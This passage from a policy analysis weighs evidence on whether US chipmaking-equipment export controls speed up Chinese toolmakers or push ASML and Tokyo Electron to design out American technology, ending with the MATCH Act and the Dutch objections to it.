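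Chinese toolmakers can gain market share even if Chinese chipmaking suffers. A fab that has to replace a Lam etcher with an inferior local one adds to their share but may produce fewer good chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that China's advanced logic capacity, mostly at SMIC, has grown only modestly since 2020. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC still depends on foreign tools for its most advanced memory chips, though it wants 70% of its tools to be Chinese. So the controls could be holding back China's chips, as Washington wanted, while also speeding up the replacement of American tools that critics warned about.

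### A comparison group from 2007

An older American rule allows a proper estimate of what would have happened without controls. In July 2006 the Commerce Department drafted restrictions on exports to China that covered 77 customs categories of goods with both civilian and military uses. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 categories, and in June 2007 it imposed controls on the other 59.

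*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods before 2007 with companies that had imported only the goods that officials dropped. The second group is used to estimate what the first would have done without the rule. If the two groups were on similar paths beforehand, any gap that opens after 2007 is a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect.

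The affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications in the controlled technologies rose by 65.1%. The response came mainly from private companies.

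Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies, but they started from almost none. The increase was about seven applications a year for every hundred suppliers.

The comparison is good but imperfect, because officials chose which 18 categories to drop by considering military usefulness, the size of American exports and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere. If Beijing was increasing its support for militarily useful industries at the same time, some of the estimated effect came from that support. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected company with a similar unaffected one, the patent results held up but the R&D increase was no longer statistically significant. The supplier results depend on tax records from 2014, so some suppliers may have won their customers because of the rule.

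The rule also reduced affected companies' sales by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7%. The data end in 2013, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation lasted or made companies much more productive. Patent applications also don't show that a company can build a machine that runs day and night in a fab.

The study matters for today's controls mainly because it contradicts the general claim that Chinese firms innovate at the same pace whatever Washington does. By 2007 Beijing had already called for self-sufficiency in chips, yet private companies still changed their behaviour when they were cut off from American goods. The 49.1% figure can't be used to estimate the effect on chipmaking tools, because they are far harder to copy than most of what the 2007 rule covered. And if Chinese toolmakers were already spending nearly all the money they could use by 2022, another shock would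 have had less effect.

### Why Chinese fabs changed suppliers

Before the controls, Chinese fabs bought few Chinese tools despite state funding. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell note in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that local equipment held only about 10 to 15% of the home market. They argue that the controls gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they had lacked, because a fab that might lose its foreign suppliers has its own reasons to want a local one. Allen, also writing for CSIS, reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

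Their explanation is persuasive, but they overstate the case with their numbers. The 35% for 2025 that they compare with the 10 to 15% appears to be a share of installed tools rather than of spending. They also write that 35% beats the Made in China 2025 target of 30%, but that target applied to tools for 20–14 nm chips, where Chinese equipment is weaker. More usefully, they quote an earlier CSIS study in which American toolmakers said their Chinese sales were growing much more slowly than they would have if fabs had not been designing out American equipment. That is a direct estimate of the missing comparison, although the toolmakers want looser controls.

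In Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a former Naura employee said that fabs such as SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the American restrictions of 2023 left them no choice. Naura also began making a part that holds wafers in place, to replace worn ones in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service. In that case, an American control clearly created an order for a Chinese company. A handful of accounts can't show how common such cases are.

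Beijing is now also pushing fabs to buy Chinese tools. Three people told Reuters that companies seeking approval to build or expand a plant must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, but officials usually reject applications that fall short. They are more lenient with advanced production lines, for which Chinese tools are not yet fully available. Fabs are therefore choosing Chinese suppliers even for tools they could still buy abroad.

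Supporters of the controls can point out that Beijing is replacing equipment that nobody has banned, and that an earlier version of the rule predates the October 2022 controls. In a 2021 Nikkei report carried by KrASIA, a Chinese chip executive described an unwritten understanding that at least 30% of the tools in any new production line must come from local vendors. A stricter quota might therefore have come without the controls.

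But the 30% norm seems to have had limited force. Two years later, Chinese toolmakers still had no more than about 15% of the home market by value. Part of the gap may arise because the norm counts tools rather than their value, and because fabs were stockpiling foreign machines. The former Naura employee's account also suggests that fabs kept avoiding Chinese tools while they could still get American ones. Beijing's ambition did predate the controls, as supporters of the controls say, but it took the loss of American suppliers to make some Chinese chipmakers cooperate.

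## Can foreign toolmakers remove American technology?

Critics of the controls also fear that foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron will remove American technology from their machines. Supporters reply that engineering and American law make this nearly impossible.

### Parts, chips and people

In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire told a House subcommittee that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced tools rely on very sophisticated components that only American firms make. McGuire is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations and worked on technology controls at the White House and State Department. He is an advocate as well as an expert, since he endorses every recommendation in the House Select Committee's report.

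McGuire didn't name the components or estimate how long it would take to replace them. Elsewhere in his testimony, while arguing for controls on Japanese component makers, he said that toolmakers often design machines to take competing parts from several vendors. Both statements can be true if a machine has a few parts with only one possible supplier and many with several. In that case, some American suppliers would be secure and others replaceable.

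ASML's conduct is better evidence of its dependence on the United States. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licences to send items to two Chinese chipmakers with ties to Huawei, and to its repair subsidiaries in China. The House Select Committee on the CCP infers that ASML needed its American subsidiaries to maintain those customers' machines fully. If it could have done all the work from the Netherlands, it would have had little reason to apply. ASML also depends heavily on specialised suppliers outside the United States. It told investors that if the German company Zeiss stopped supplying its optics for long, it would effectively have to stop doing business.

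US export controls would still apply to a machine after its American parts were replaced, because the foreign direct product rule also covers machines containing chips made with American technology. McGuire says a company could avoid the rule only by removing American technology from the entire chip supply chain, which he calls "effectively impossible."

The maker of a listed machine still needs whatever US permission it needed before unless it removes every link to American technology. It therefore has no legal reason to start removing them unless it expects to finish, which protects American component makers. A foreign machine of an unlisted type can escape US jurisdiction if it has little American content, so replacing some American parts may be worthwhile. If Washington lists more types of machine, companies have less to gain from partial redesigns and more to gain from complete ones.

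The rule therefore makes American technology much harder to design out, but it doesn't remove the motive to do so. How long this lasts depends partly on China, which McGuire says is the only country trying to build a chip supply chain free of American technology. He estimates that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make 90 nm chips, a generation first sold in 2004. Some of a machine's simpler electronics might run on chips that old, so a foreign toolmaker could conceivably buy them from such a fab one day. It would still have to replace the machine's more advanced chips and any listed American technology used to design or build the machine. That prospect is remote, but less so as Chinese equipment improves. Hinrich Foundation's *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* judged that no country could yet develop chips or equipment entirely free of American technology,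 but added that the "short run" in this industry is only a few years.

American staff are easier to remove than American chips. Industry sources told Gregory Allen for his 2024 CSIS paper that Chinese customers were requiring both American and foreign toolmakers to take all US citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. Removing US citizens has a legal benefit because the controls on American help apply to them wherever they work. Shipping from abroad also had a clear benefit when Allen was writing, just before Washington introduced its extraterritorial rules for equipment.

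Those demands are the closest that Allen, McGuire or the committee comes to documenting a foreign toolmaker's removal of American technology. None of the three describes a company that redesigned a machine to do this. Allen quotes a Japanese executive whose company planned duplicate supply chains, one for an American-led bloc and one for a Chinese-led bloc, but that was only a plan. The lack of a known case is mildly reassuring for supporters of the controls. It doesn't show what would happen under a stricter rule, because the exemptions leave Dutch and Japanese companies little reason to redesign anything yet.

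### Offshore production and backfilling

American companies have already changed where they make their machines. Allen divided the equipment sales of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in China by the value of all chipmaking equipment exported from the United States to China. The three companies account for most of those exports, so a ratio near 1 means that nearly everything they sell to China ships from the United States. The ratio was 1.1 in 2016, 1.5 in 2020, 1.6 in 2021 and 3.1 in 2024. The rise since 2021 implies that the share shipped from other countries grew from a little over a third to about two-thirds.

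Industry sources told Allen that much of the change began as a legal way around controls that then applied only to exports from American soil. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors in 2020 that he understood a new ruling would affect tools made in California. KLA also had major plants in Israel and Singapore. Applied and KLA have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest plant in Malaysia.

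The United States lost factory work this way, but the technology remained American. The loss is also the best argument for extraterritorial controls, because a rule that applies only inside the country rewards companies for moving production abroad. McGuire says Washington wrote the December 2024 rules after learning that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied firms were selling to listed Chinese fabs without a licence.

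McGuire sees signs that the new rules worked, because American toolmakers sold less to restricted fabs in the following three months, but this evidence is thin. Washington added 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time, which would have reduced sales by itself. The passage McGuire cites from the committee's report mostly concerns ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are largely exempt from the rules. Those two companies' sales to restricted companies may also have fallen in early 2025, and the committee couldn't tell whether the drop was lasting, a pause or a delay in shipments. Three months of sales data also can't show whether anyone has begun a redesign, which would take years.

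The exemptions allow foreign companies to keep selling where American ones cannot. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to such companies and ASML $2.98 billion. From 2022 to 2024 the American total fell by 56%, while the combined total for the two foreign companies more than tripled.

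Neither design-out nor the exemptions explain most of the increase in the two foreign companies' sales to restricted customers. Critics read these figures as design-out, with Chinese buyers turning from American suppliers to foreign ones. The committee blames the exemptions and says the foreign companies' sales frustrated the purpose of restricting those customers. But American sales fell by about $1 billion, while the foreign companies' sales rose by at least $2.8 billion. The committee's figures also imply that the foreign companies' total Chinese sales roughly doubled over the period, so their sales to restricted customers would have grown considerably anyway. ASML's main products have no American rival, so few of its sales can have replaced American ones. Any backfilling is more likely to be found in Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion.

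Lam's sales suggest that Chinese buyers still wanted American machines when they could get them. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million. Over the same period, according to the committee, it sold about $2 billion more to other Chinese companies that seemed to be taking over the same work, and which Washington later restricted. If fear of controls had made Chinese fabs unwilling to rely on American suppliers, Lam should have struggled to find those customers. But they may have been stockpiling, in which case their orders show that the machines were useful, not that the buyers trusted Lam.

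Backfilling also reduces American companies' sales more than it reduces US leverage. When Tokyo Electron takes a sale from Lam, Lam loses the sale and the years of servicing that follow, but Washington could still block Tokyo Electron's next sale by ending Japan's exemption.

### The case for fewer unilateral controls

That lost revenue is central to the critics' argument. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich), part of a CSIS series, argues that Washington imposed uniquely broad limits on its own toolmakers and so "turbocharged" China's effort to stop buying American equipment. On this account, Chinese fabs came to see American suppliers as unreliable and turned to suppliers in China and third countries. American companies then had less money for research and began to lose the technical lead on which American leverage depends.

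Another paper in the series, published by CSIS, distinguishes between designing out American technology (finding another source for it) and designing around it (inventing a different method). Designing around is the greater danger to leverage in the long run, because if a new method needs no American technology, Washington can't recover its position by bringing more foreign suppliers under export controls.

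The mechanism is plausible, but it is hard to see in the American companies' revenue so far. Allen found that the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Reinsch and colleagues can answer that Chinese revenue would have grown even faster without the controls, and that buyers were stockpiling tools they would otherwise have bought later. Two equipment companies with a stake in the Reinsch paper's conclusion funded it: Applied Materials, which is one of the three toolmakers, and Onto Innovation.

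Reinsch and colleagues recommend that Washington limit further unilateral controls and offer allies new incentives to join multilateral ones. The Select Committee also prefers agreement with allies and suggests offering them lower tariffs. The two differ mainly over what to do if allies refuse.

Commercial communications satellites are the usual precedent for the fear that allied companies will redesign their products to exclude American technology. The Hinrich Foundation calls them the most notable earlier case of this "design-out". In 1999 the United States began to control these satellites as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). One controlled American component could then bring an entire European satellite under American export law. European industry responded in the 2000s with satellites marketed as "ITAR-free", and China bought some of them.

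The satellite case shows that allied companies will remove American parts when the law makes it worthwhile and the engineering allows it. Supporters can reply that the engineering was much easier for satellites. A satellite maker could escape the rules by buying different components, whereas a toolmaker would also need chips made without any American machines. That is a strong reason to expect a redesign of chipmaking tools to take longer, but customers and governments might still pay for it, even at great expense, if Washington gave them enough reason to.

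### The MATCH Act and the Dutch response

The Select Committee wants to extend American jurisdiction in three ways. It would restrict all equipment for 300 mm wafers, the largest size, throughout China, and apply the foreign direct product rule to allied machines if allied governments didn't impose the same restrictions. It would bar allied companies from selling any chipmaking equipment to restricted Chinese companies. It would also limit servicing by foreigners, using an existing American rule against working on illegally exported goods. The Commerce Department would state in guidance that advanced Chinese fabs had probably obtained equipment illegally, and anyone servicing that equipment would then need a licence.

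McGuire proposes a similar sequence. Washington would suspend the exemptions for all 33 countries and restore each country's exemption once that country matched American controls. He says the United States built its export-control coalition against Russia in much the same way in 2022.

Congress is now close to passing a version of this, the MATCH Act. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the executive branch had made no substantive change to the chip controls since December 2024. Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced the bill on 2 April 2026, with John Moolenaar among the original cosponsors (Office of Congressman Baumgartner, *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim led the Senate version.

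Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill, as introduced, would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

*Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) gives the sponsors' main argument, which is that the bill aims to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment they cannot build. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that controls speed up Chinese toolmakers, but it doesn't address whether Dutch or Japanese toolmakers will redesign their machines to remove American technology.

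The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. In July, senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that congressional leaders could release the combined bill within days. Negotiators had kept the 150-day period but dropped a proposed ban on servicing. Companies such as ASML would instead need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

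The Dutch government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's Chinese sales was unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Dutch members of parliament have backed the government, and some want Europe to take protective measures, 快科技 reports. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

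If fabs in other countries eventually made up for the lost Chinese orders, as ASML's former chief executive expected, ASML would lose less in the long run and could justify spending less on a redesign to avoid that loss.

Whether the MATCH Act encourages toolmakers to remove American technology depends on how allies respond. If the Netherlands adopted equivalent controls, ASML would gain nothing by removing it, because Dutch law would block the sale whatever the machine contained. If the Netherlands refused and Washington imposed its own controls, the American technology in ASML's machines could be the only legal barrier to selling them to Chinese customers. ASML would then have its strongest reason yet to remove that technology, and the Dutch government might help. The Act's supporters would be relying entirely on McGuire's judgement that removing it is effectively impossible.

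Restrictions on servicing carry less of this risk. ASML might eventually design a new machine without American technology, but that wouldn't change the hundreds already in Chinese fabs. McGuire believes China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help. A threat to stop servicing them would therefore give Washington leverage that a redesign could not quickly remove, provided ASML and the Dutch government complied.
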